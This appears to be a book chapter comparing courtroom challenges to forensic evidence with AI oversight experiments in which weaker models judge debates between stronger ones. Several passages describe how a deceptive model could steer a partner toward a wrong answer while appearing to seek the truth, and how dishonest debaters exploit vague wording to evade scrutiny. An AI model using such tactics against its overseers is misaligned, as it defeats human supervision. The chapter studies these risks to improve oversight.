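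Payne testified that corrosion inside the barrel made it impossible to say with certainty whether any bullet had come from the revolver, and that the bullets from the three crimes did not match one another. On cross-examination he admitted that he had testified about firearms only twice in eight years, once about a shotgun, and that he had asked one of the state's experts for help with the microscope. The prosecutor ended by asking Payne, who had one eye, how many eyes he had. In his closing argument the prosecutor contrasted Payne with examiners who did this work every day. The jury convicted Hinton and voted 10–2 for a death sentence.

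Three much better qualified examiners testified for Hinton in 2002. One had run the FBI's firearms unit, and the other two had each given evidence in several hundred cases. None could match any of the bullets to the revolver. One of them asked the state's examiner to show how he had reached his conclusion, and the examiner refused.

Alabama's courts still upheld the conviction, partly on the ground that Payne had already told the jury everything a better expert could have said. The U.S. Supreme Court said Payne's testimony would have helped a great deal if the jury had believed it, and told the state courts to consider whether a better expert might have created a reasonable doubt. Alabama's own scientists then retested the bullets and could not match them to the gun, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Anthony Ray Hinton*. Hinton was released in April 2015, after nearly 30 years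 in prison (Associated Press, 2015).

Hinton's defence met three of the four conditions for correcting an error. Payne saw the bullets, recognised that the match was doubtful and said so. The jurors could not judge the microscopic marks themselves, so they had to compare the witnesses. They reasonably cared that Payne had struggled with the microscope, and this led them to the wrong answer. An opponent's competence therefore matters both for finding an error and for persuading the judge that it is real. Each examiner's accuracy on bullets of known origin would have been a better guide than their careers, but nobody gave the jury that information.

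The ruling does not entitle defendants to a good expert. The Supreme Court faulted Hinton's lawyer for misunderstanding the funding law, and said it was not inviting courts to compare the experts a lawyer hired with those he might have hired. If the lawyer had known about the money and chosen Payne anyway, Hinton would probably have lost. Alabama's test for an expert at the time did not ensure a good one either, since a witness needed only to know more about the subject than an average layperson.

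### People v. Castro

The clearest success for a well-equipped defence came in New York in 1989. Two years earlier, somebody had stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Police found a small bloodstain on the watch of a local handyman, José Castro, who said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a private laboratory, reported that DNA from the stain matched Ponce's and that only about one Hispanic person in 100 million shared that pattern.

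Until then, American courts had admitted DNA evidence with little resistance. Castro's lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld (later Garrett's co-author), contested the evidence in a pre-trial hearing that lasted about twelve weeks. They recruited scientists of the same standing as the prosecution's, including the geneticist Eric Lander. These experts studied the films on which the DNA appeared as dark bands, instead of relying on the laboratory's summary.

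They found that Lifecodes had broken its own rules. In one test, Ponce's blood gave three bands and the blood on the watch gave five. Lifecodes had dismissed the extra two as nonhuman contamination without doing an experiment to check. (Analysts had similarly explained away awkward blood types by blaming bacteria.) In another test, the bands differed in length by slightly more than Lifecodes' limit for a match, but it had declared a match by eye.

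The laboratory had also overstated how rare the pattern was. It counted two bands as a match if their lengths were within three standard deviations of each other, where a standard deviation is the typical size of its measurement error. But when it counted how many people in its database had a similar band, it used a range of only two thirds of a standard deviation. If lengths were spread evenly, the wider range would take in 4.5 times as many people. The error multiplies with each band, so with four bands the pattern would look 4.5⁴, or about 410, times rarer than it should.

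During the hearing, Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist and prosecution expert, proposed that the scientists from both sides meet without the lawyers. In May 1989, experts from both sides said in a joint statement that the data were not reliable enough to show whether the samples matched, and that a scientific journal would not have accepted them. The trial judge, Gerald Sheindlin, ruled that DNA testing was acceptable in principle but excluded the claim that the blood was Ponce's. He would have let the jury hear that it was not Castro's.

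Castro later pleaded guilty and said that the blood was Ponce's, so the unsupported claim that the defence experts had exposed happened to be true. They were still right to challenge it, because the same shortcuts could have produced a match with an innocent person's watch. But *Castro* is evidence about finding bad reasoning, and only indirectly about finding false conclusions.

Standards for DNA testing improved over the following years. A working group led by the FBI published guidelines in 1989, and a committee of the National Research Council recommended stricter practices in 1992. According to Garrett and Neufeld, Congress also set up a DNA Advisory Board to provide quality standards, and a federal measurement institute produced criteria for declaring a match. Sheindlin's ruling in *Castro* and the published criticism gave laboratories a reason to write down their rules and follow them,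 but the case was not the only cause of the improvement, because the FBI's group had begun work before the hearing. The Houston laboratory's work on Josiah Sutton's case ten years later shows that much still depended on whether a laboratory followed the standards.

In DNA cases, the defence could also find experts who knew the science as well as Lifecodes did, because molecular biologists in universities used similar methods every day and did not depend on police work. Hair and bite-mark comparison lacked this advantage. With more money, the defence in a bite-mark case would probably have hired another dentist who practised the method and might have been just as overconfident.

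### Experts who meet before they testify

Roberts's meeting was improvised, but courts in several countries now order something similar. In England, the rules for criminal cases let a trial judge direct the two sides' experts to discuss the issues and write a statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In court, nobody may refer to anything else from the discussion without permission, so the experts have some freedom to admit weaknesses.

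Such a meeting can greatly narrow a dispute when both experts have the records. In the civil case over the Post Office's Horizon system, which ended in 2019, the two sides' computing experts agreed in a joint statement that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 distinct bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. They disagreed about how much the bugs mattered, but the judge no longer had to decide whether they existed. Nine years earlier, Seema Misra's expert had lacked the records needed to establish that they did.

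Some courts go further and hear the experts together, a procedure called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". Australian courts and tribunals developed it, mainly for cases without juries. The experts usually write a joint statement first. They then sit side by side while the judge takes them through the points still in dispute. They can answer and question each other directly, and lawyers can ask questions too. If one expert makes a bad technical argument, the other can reply at once, whereas in ordinary cross-examination the reply comes from a lawyer who may not follow the argument.

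Courts have good reasons to be cautious about concurrent evidence in criminal trials. A defendant does not have to help the prosecution, and a candid discussion between experts could show the prosecution how to repair its case. A fluent or senior expert may dominate the other. If the trial judge leads the discussion, jurors may take a sceptical question as a hint about the verdict. Two experts with the same training may also agree on a mistake. Studies of concurrent evidence have mostly asked judges, lawyers and experts what they thought of it. Many liked it, but that does not show that it makes decisions more accurate.

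The procedure also needs a capable expert on each side. A meeting between Payne and the state's examiners might have gone badly for Hinton.

### Testing how good an AI critic has to be

Courts can't control how much the opponent knows, but experimenters can choose the model that plays the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as debater and a weaker one as judge. The tasks had answers that software could check. Three pairs worked on 976 programming contest problems, and the other two on 120 logic puzzles in which a solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

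The stronger model first wrote a solution as the proposer. A copy of it, acting as critic, then decided whether the solution was right and argued for that view. The two sides wrote speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds, and the judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic. Because neither condition forced a model to argue against its own assessment of the solution, consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in experiments that assigned the consultant's answer.

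The experiment scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores, a measure known as macro-F1. Plain accuracy would overrate a judge that approved everything. If 70 of 100 solutions were right, that judge would be 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 41 out of 100 because it would never catch a wrong solution.

The table gives the gain in this score from adding a critic. Its last two columns show how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had done some checking of its own, such as tracing the program through an example.

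| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
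| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two results were too small to distinguish from zero, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. With Gemini, the judge wrongly accepted a solution in 18.3% of all cases after a consultancy and 8.3% after a debate. Since 37.5% of the solutions were wrong, the share of wrong solutions the judge caught rose from about 51% to 78%. By the same calculation, it rose from 39% to 67% for the larger Qwen pair and from 30% to 53% for Claude. Wrongful rejections did not increase in any of the three, so the critic made the judge better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones, not just more suspicious. But if developers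 trained the Claude model on these verdicts, almost half of its wrong solutions would still earn a reward.

Running two independent consultants instead of one did not have the same effect. The score rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The extra text helped only when it came from a model assessing the proposer's solution.

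### Knowing more than the judge

Checking an answer was easier than producing one for every model in the experiment. The debaters solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, and as critics they classified between 76% and 91% of solutions correctly. Checking was also easier for the two pairs that gained nothing, so this can't explain why the other pairs gained.

The pairs differed in whether the critic classified solutions better than the unaided judge. It did in the pairs that gained, but in the gpt-oss pair it was slightly worse, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was better by less than one point. A critic may be an excellent programmer and still not help a judge that already classifies solutions about as well as it does. In the pairs that gained, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, so the judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability and would have repeated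 many of its mistakes.

To test this further, the experimenters gave the larger Qwen debates to a stronger judge, the same model as the critic. The score after a consultancy rose from 69 to about 81, while the score after a debate stayed at about 84. The benefit of a critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the judge needed less help.

A defence lawyer without scientific training is in much the same position as the critics that made no difference. The lawyer may be cleverer than the average juror and far more experienced in court, but neither starts out knowing whether one person's blood type can mask another's. An expert gives the defence someone who knows more about the science than the jurors do.

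### Checking the criticism

A better critic is not enough if the judge only summarises its objection, as if it were testimony, without working out whether it is true. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one case in which the judge did this and one in which it worked out whether the objection was true.

In the case that worked, the task was to build a tree, a branching network of points, with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of all its subtrees. A point's subtree is made up of that point and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, but the true minimum is higher. The total is smallest when one point is at the top and all the others are directly below it, which gives n + (n − 1), or 2n − 1, for n points. A tree with three points therefore needs a total of at least 5, but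 the program would try to build one with a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge derived it again, tried three points with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

In the case that failed, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that another program gave the wrong answer for an input of zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and declared the critic wrong with 99% confidence. The judge could have seen that there was no such rule by reading the few lines of code in front of it.

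The reviews of the judges' reasoning suggest that this was a pattern. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the sampled correct verdicts after a consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. The judge seems to have checked less because a critic was present. An AI model did these reviews and no person checked its consistency, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a 51-point drop is too large to come from minor scoring errors.

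Telling a judge to check harder can also make its verdicts worse. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and run its own test. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them by inventing a bug that a line in the program prevented. Removing those instructions raised the larger Qwen judge's score after a consultancy by about eight points, which is why the gain from debate halved. The gpt-oss judge did worse without them, so developers would have to test the instructions on each model they use as a judge.

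With only five pairs, the explanation is plausible but far from established. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether a much better critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a mediocre critic would help one that does. The pairs also differed in general ability and in their tasks; a program can be tested on an input of zero, but no test of a research plan is as decisive. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test both conditions before relying on debate, by comparing the critic with the judge on a small set of questions with known answers and then reading some of the debates to see whether the judge checks the objections.

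The experiment also tests independent criticism more than forced opposition, because the critic was free to agree. Its agreement was sometimes its most useful contribution. When Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, it wrongly rejected correct ones in 21% of all cases. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, that fell below 1%. A critic that had to attack every solution could not have given this reassurance. In this respect, the critic was more like an expert who reports honestly to the defence, even when the report is unwelcome, than an advocate who must find an objection.

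### One good objection

The experimenters also cut the debates short, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those after a full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, the short version used about half as much text and cost roughly $21 for the whole set of problems, compared with $58 for the full debates.

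This makes sense if a critic helps by giving the judge one specific thing to check. Once the judge knows to try three points with a total of 3, another speech about the program adds little. Rebuttals also failed to correct some bad objections. In one puzzle, the critic claimed that the proposer's grid had a 7 where it had a 6, and repeated the claim after the proposer quoted the row.

The result applies to verdicts reached in a single sitting by models that had not been trained to debate. Rebuttals might be more useful if debaters were trained to use them, or might discourage critics from making careless objections. They may also matter more when no single check can settle the question, as at the *Castro* hearing, where the experts needed weeks to establish what the films showed and which of the laboratory's rules applied.

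### Letting the models settle their differences

*Castro*'s joint statement suggests that two capable experts could instead work out together who is right and report the result. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI systems in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to pairs of models and kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In the collaborative condition, each looked for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, and could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion stopped when they agreed. A much weaker model then read the transcript and chose an answer.

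Judges were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative discussion and 49.2% of the time after a debate, averaged over twelve combinations of models, question sets and judges. Collaboration did better in ten of the twelve. Without help, the judges were right 19.6% of the time.

Other figures from the experiment make collaboration look less impressive. Showing the judge separate arguments from both models, with no interaction, gave 57.0%. Always following the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration, though a real judge might not know which model was stronger. Most of collaboration's advantage over debate also came from one pair of models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, where it was 21.3 points, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

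Collaboration leaves the judge little to decide. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues examined. This helps when the judge is weak and the models tend to converge on the truth. With stronger judges, debate did better than collaboration by about three or four points, presumably because those judges could use the arguments.

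When the models agree on a wrong answer, the judge has almost no chance of noticing. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. In their hardest set of questions, either GPT-4o or Claude had started with the right answer in every case. Judges who read the two models' discussions were right only about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% for judges who read the models' separate arguments. During discussion, the model that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than the other model adopted it.

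The experiment also assumed that both models were honestly looking for the truth. That assumption is reasonable for Roberts and Lander, who had reputations outside the courtroom and little to gain from a false match, but it is harder to justify for an AI system whose honesty is in doubt. A deceptive model could pretend to search for the crux while steering its partner towards the wrong answer, and the judge would then see two experts in agreement.

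The scientists in *Castro* could say that the evidence supported neither side. These models had to keep one answer or adopt the other, so a pair that discovered a flaw in both arguments had no way to report it. Designers could let models reject both answers and, borrowing from the English rules, require them to list the points still in dispute. They could also have each model write down its objections before the discussion begins, and give the judge those objections along with the final agreement. The judge could then check any specific, verifiable objection that a model had abandoned.

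## Cross-examining the expert or calling another

A defence that has found a weakness in forensic evidence can question the prosecution's expert about it, or call a rebuttal expert to explain it to the jury. Questioning adds little expense, but the defence may not be able to afford a rebuttal expert. Researchers test the effect of each option in mock trials, in which volunteers read or watch an invented case and give a verdict. The researchers can change one part of the case and keep the rest the same, which is impossible in a real trial.

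### Sensitivity and general doubt

A challenge may make jurors more sensitive to the quality of evidence, or it may just make them more doubtful in general. The figures in this table are invented.

| | No challenge | Challenge that spreads doubt | Challenge that exposes the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurors who believe sound evidence | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Jurors who believe unsound evidence | 80% | 50% | 50% |
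| Difference | 0 points | 0 points | 30 points |

In an experiment that used only unsound evidence, the two challenges would look identical.

General doubt can still be useful if most of the evidence is bad. If 30 of every 100 pieces of evidence are unsound, the average juror who hears no challenge believes 24 of the unsound pieces and rejects 14 of the sound ones, making 38 mistakes. General doubt raises the total to 50, while a challenge that exposes the flaw lowers it to 29. If 60 of every 100 pieces are unsound, general doubt helps slightly, cutting the mistakes from 56 to 50. General doubt would be a bad policy for a laboratory that is usually right, but it would probably have been a good one for FBI hair examiners in the 1980s, when exaggeration was routine.

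Real experts produce the same problem. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions* reports that mock jurors became less likely to convict after an expert told them about false confessions. However, it made no difference whether the interrogators had used a false-evidence ploy, a tactic known to produce false confessions.

### Questioning the prosecution's expert

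Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, followed their experiment on cautious wording with a second one on cross-examination. The sample was 1,260 people, according to a summary by CSAFE (2020), a forensic research centre at Iowa State University. In the case they read, a masked robber fired a shot into the floor of a shop, and two days later police stopped the defendant's car and found a handgun. Depending on the version, an examiner reported that the bullet matched the gun, that he could not exclude the gun, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Some participants also read a cross-examination.

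*Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) later reused these case materials and described the questioning. The examiner conceded that he relied on personal judgment and that no formal rule defined a match. He had seen differences between the bullets but considered them "not meaningful". He said he had never made an error, and he did not know about the 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which criticised his field.

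A scientist would probably find those answers damaging, but they did not noticeably change the mock jurors' verdicts or their view of the evidence. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier had predicted that cross-examination would reduce guilty verdicts, depending on how the examiner worded his conclusion. Perhaps an experienced examiner's claim of perfect accuracy reassured some jurors.

In *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence*, Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper (2025) found that cross-examination did have an effect. They asked 114 potential jurors how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that an expert's statement about a bullet was valid. One group read only a judge's instruction about weighing evidence. Another read a cross-examination that cited criticism of firearms comparison, and it lowered their certainty. A third group also read a redirect examination, in which the lawyer who had called the expert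 asked follow-up questions and pointed out that courts routinely admit such evidence, but this did not reverse the drop.

In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) gave an invented case to real jurors at a county courthouse. The case depended on a dentist who had compared a bite mark with the defendant's teeth. In some versions he admitted under questioning that his interpretation was subjective, and in some that he had known facts about the case that were irrelevant to the comparison and could have biased him. Each admission made jurors trust him less and convict less often than when the lawyers did not raise the issue.

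A third line of questioning concerns the examiner's record. In a blind proficiency test, a laboratory gives examiners samples of known origin without telling them it is a test. *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports two experiments on whether jurors use the results. According to CSAFE's *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020), 1,398 people took part in the first and 1,420 in the second. The central evidence was either a bite mark on a victim's arm or a fingerprint on a robber's gun. Depending on the version, the examiner had made no mistakes in the past year's tests, had made six, claimed to be highly proficient without offering proof, or did not mention proficiency.

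The examiner with six mistakes won fewer convictions than the others in both experiments. In the second, a defence lawyer cross-examined some of the examiners. This reduced guilty votes and ratings for the error-prone examiner, while the examiner with a perfect record withstood it better than the rest. This result is closer to sensitivity than the others, because the same questioning did more harm to the worse examiner. The effect was modest, though. Jurors who heard from the examiner with six mistakes still convicted 65% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second. The scores also changed jurors' views of the examiner but not of the method.

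A cross-examiner can use such a record only if the laboratory discloses it. CSAFE warns that a laboratory could gain a large advantage by disclosing only its good scores.

The most discouraging result comes from an experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera, described in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. A psychologist testified to 192 mock jurors about an intelligence test. In the sound version of her testimony, the test was highly reliable, meaning it gave consistent scores, and she had no expectation about the result when she gave the test. In another version, the test was less reliable. In a third, she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes, so she might have expected low scores.

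Under cross-examination, the psychologist told the jury how reliable the test was, and in the third version she admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid. The jurors still did not judge the sound version more favourably than the flawed ones, apparently because they did not see why the differences mattered.

Some flaws are easier to explain. Chorn and Kovera note that in two earlier studies, cross-examination had taught jurors to spot a missing control group, which is a set of subjects who do not receive the treatment. Most people can understand that without one, nobody can tell whether the treatment caused the result. They have more trouble seeing how an examiner's expectations can change a measurement, and many errors in forensic comparison are of this kind.

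### Calling a rebuttal expert

Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a robbery case in which a fingerprint expert linked the defendant to the crime. Some participants then heard from one of three defence experts. The first explained how errors can occur in fingerprint comparison generally. The second examined the crime-scene print and thought it unsuitable for comparison. The third compared it with the defendant's print and concluded that the defendant had not left it. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2021) reports how participants voted.

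| What participants heard | Voted to convict |
| --- | --- |
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Prosecution expert, then the general risk of error | 58% |
| Prosecution expert, then a finding that the print was unsuitable | 38% |
| Prosecution expert, then a finding that excluded the defendant | 32% |

The fingerprint testimony added 52 percentage points to the conviction rate. The general rebuttal removed 18 of them, or about a third. The expert who called the print unsuitable removed 38, and the one who excluded the defendant removed 44, or about 85%. A defence that can afford an expert would therefore do better to pay for a new examination of the print than for a general rebuttal.

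The jurors' own values also affected the result. Mitchell and Garrett asked them beforehand whether it was worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. After hearing that the print was unsuitable, jurors who thought wrongful acquittals were worse put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 69% on average, while the others put it at about 55%. When the expert excluded the defendant, the groups' averages were closer, between 48% and 53%.

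These are large effects, but the experiment did not vary whether the prosecution's expert was right. A defence expert who wrongly excluded a guilty man would have given the same testimony and won the same votes. The jurors had two confident experts and no way to check either, so many treated the evidence as evenly balanced.

*The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, 2024) found a similar pattern for bullets. The study tested defence firearms examiners who reached different conclusions, and research scientists who explained the field's weaknesses. Most participants convicted when nobody rebutted the prosecution's examiner, and significantly fewer did so when the defence called an expert. Participants who heard a defence expert also rated firearms comparison as less reliable, both in the case and in general. Scientific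 criticism may justify lower trust in the whole field here, but a rebuttal could have the same effect on a field that deserved more trust.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, varied the quality of the expert evidence in a simulated murder trial. A conventional opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the experts without helping them recognise which research was valid. In Levett's earlier work, jurors convicted more often when a prosecution expert opposed the defence's expert, whether or not the defence expert's methods were sound. It also made no difference whether the prosecution's expert discussed those methods or gave more ordinary testimony.

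Levett's results do not contradict the fingerprint experiment, because an opposing expert can change many votes without making jurors any better at finding the truth. The fingerprint experiment measured only the change in votes, while Levett also measured whether jurors became better at finding the truth.

### Juries that discussed the evidence

Most of these experiments collected individual votes, but real jurors discuss the case. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, put 192 students into 32 juries of six. The juries listened to a civil trial in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. Each side's expert described a study on rats. One study had a control group, realistic dosing and peer review, and the other had none of these. The two experts had similar credentials and fees. Half the juries heard the strong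 study from the worker's expert, and half heard it from the company's.

In every trial, the lawyers attacked both experts over their qualifications, their pay and how often they testified. In half the trials, the cross-examination of the weaker expert also exposed the flaws in the study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, then rated it again after up to half an hour of discussion.

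| Average credibility rating | Strong expert | Weak expert | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal attacks only, before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Personal attacks only, after discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Flaws exposed too, before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Flaws exposed too, after discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Before the discussion, even students who had just heard about the missing control group rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards they clearly preferred the stronger one, whose rating had gone up. General doubt would have lowered both ratings. During the discussion, a juror who had understood the objection could explain it to the others, which can't happen in an experiment that isolates jurors.

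The evidence about verdicts is weaker. Salerno and colleagues combined each student's verdict and confidence into a 22-point accuracy score. After discussion, the average score rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 16.3 to 17.5 when the lawyer had exposed the flaws and from 15.3 to 16.5 when the lawyer had made only personal attacks. Salerno and colleagues still conclude that discussion improved accuracy only when the flaws had been exposed, based on a statistical model that also accounts for how much each student enjoys thinking hard. In the model, students who enjoy it less became less accurate after hearing only personal attacks, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the stronger study supported.

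In the recorded discussions, about 80% of the remarks about the experts concerned their research, and 14% concerned matters such as pay and credentials, which had no bearing on which study was better. Juries that made relatively more of these personal remarks were more likely to reach the right verdict, although the result was barely statistically significant. Salerno and colleagues think that students who already favoured the stronger study used such remarks to win over people whom the science had not convinced.

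The design also made the right answer easier to reach, because the lawyers criticised the content of the flawed study only. Students who simply sided against whichever research was attacked would have looked like good judges of science. A stricter test would include a misleading attack on the sound study, such as a complaint about a harmless detail of the dosing.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Shooter and colleagues asked about certainty, which can fall without changing a verdict. A juror who needs 90% certainty to convict will still convict if questioning lowers their certainty from 98% to 92%. The difference in measures can't fully explain the null result for firearms, because Garrett, Scurich and Crozier also asked jurors how likely it was that the defendant's gun had fired the bullet, and cross-examination did not affect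 those estimates either.

Jurors may also recognise better evidence but not use it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated an expert who relied on research as stronger than experts who relied on clinical intuition, but this difference did not consistently affect their verdicts.

Cross-examination about possible bias had an effect in Thompson and Scurich's study but not in Chorn and Kovera's. These results need not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Thompson and Scurich compared a biased expert whose bias the lawyer had exposed with one whose bias the lawyer had not. Chorn and Kovera tested whether jurors could tell a possibly biased tester from an unbiased one. A cross-examination that made jurors doubt any expert, biased or not, would have an effect in the first comparison but not in the second.

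Prior trust in the method also matters. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer using filmed trials and deliberating juries. When the expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors, jurors valued bite-mark evidence less but found fingerprint evidence more credible. They probably trusted fingerprints already and took the concession as a sign of honesty. Garrett and Mitchell's earlier experiment found the opposite for fingerprints, so the effect may also depend on how the expert words the concession.

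The target of the challenge also seems to matter. Specific information about the examiner or the print usually had more effect than criticism of the whole field, and in the fingerprint experiment the general lecture was the weakest rebuttal. But information about an expert can also mislead jurors. In Hinton's trial, accurate information about Andrew Payne's inexperience led them to disbelieve his correct opinion.

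A question is useful if a sound expert can answer it better than an unsound one. Every firearms examiner must admit to using personal judgment, so that admission cannot help a jury decide which examiners to believe. A question about test results can help, because an examiner who made no mistakes will answer it differently from one who made six. Thompson and Scurich suggest that laboratories can protect their experts from accusations of bias by keeping irrelevant facts from them. A question about bias would then favor careful experts over careless ones. Chorn and Kovera's experiment shows that jurors may still miss the difference if nobody explains why it matters.

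When a lawyer challenges every expert, the challenges don't help the court tell which experts are unreliable. Chorn and Kovera cite an earlier study in which 95% of attorneys said they would ask the judge to exclude an opposing expert, and the quality of the expert's research made no difference to their answers.

### Limits of mock trials

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison. Many read a few pages at home. The firearms case had no opening or closing speeches and no other witnesses. CSAFE recommends that future studies use video testimony and let jurors discuss the case. Salerno and colleagues did have jurors discuss the case, but the jurors were students with an average age of 19, and each version of the cross-examination had only 16 juries.

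The researchers also write the expert's concessions. Thompson and Scurich's dentist admits in the script that his judgment was subjective, but a real expert might deny it or give a long answer that the lawyer cannot follow. The researchers also know where the flaw is, whereas the lawyer at Gary Dotson's trial would first have had to discover that one person's blood type can mask another's. These experiments therefore mainly test whether jurors respond once somebody has asked the right question, and provide little evidence about how often real lawyers find it.

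The apparent advantage of rebuttal experts over cross-examination comes mostly from comparing separate studies that used different crimes, methods and scripts. Rebuttal experts plausibly affect verdicts more reliably, because they can bring new evidence. The case that either approach makes jurors more sensitive to the quality of evidence depends mainly on the proficiency scores and the rat studies.

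### The same case with an AI juror

Pompedda and colleagues gave the firearms case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it for 5,600 verdicts. The model convicted in 521 of the 2,800 trials without cross-examination and in four of the 2,800 with it. In half of the trials, the model also received the 2016 report on forensic science, which on its own almost eliminated convictions. When the model did not receive the report and the examiner declared a simple match, it convicted in 98 of 200 trials without cross-examination and in none of 200 with it. In the first firearms experiment, 61% of the human jurors had convicted after a simple match.

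The model was very responsive to cross-examination, but that does not necessarily make it a good juror. Every trial used the same contested method and, where there was questioning, the same script, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o would have kept trusting a sound expert under the same kind of attack. When the examiner called the comparison inconclusive, cross-examination slightly raised the model's estimate that the defendant had fired the gun. This may be a sign that the model came to distrust the examiner, which would give it less reason to rely on his findings in either direction. A developer who uses a model to judge debates would want to test it with strong attacks on correct answers before taking its scepticism as a good sign.

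### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

A witness under cross-examination can evade questions by adapting each answer to what the lawyer seems to want. Barnes and colleagues saw similar evasion in debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019. They first tried to stop it by narrowing the argument. Each debater supported a claim with a few short statements, the opponent objected, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. Debaters then found it harder to change the subject, but dishonest ones could still exploit vague wording.

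In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and push aside more water, making the tub overflow. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The ice alone does push aside more water once the air escapes, but the total amount pushed aside does not increase, so the tub need not overflow. If "the iceberg" includes the air, pushing aside more water would make the tub overflow, but it does not push aside more. When the opponent attacked one step, the debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. The opponent did not have enough space to explain the trick, and the judge found it hard to follow.

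Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent from just after it made the claim. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the debater can quote an answer in an argument to the judge.

Here the honest debater would ask whether the displacement includes the air. If the copies all say it covers only the ice, the debater attacks the conclusion that the tub overflows. If they all include the air, the debater attacks the claim about the iceberg sinking, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies disagree, the debater shows the judge the contradiction. If a copy refuses to answer, the debater can quote the refusal, and the opponent will find it harder to rely on the claim.

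Courts have only a rough equivalent in an expert's earlier testimony. At Neil Miller's trial, for example, a lawyer with the right transcript could have confronted David Brody, the Boston analyst, with what he had told another jury eleven months earlier about diluted stains. But a debater can ask an old copy new questions, while a transcript contains only the questions someone asked at the time.

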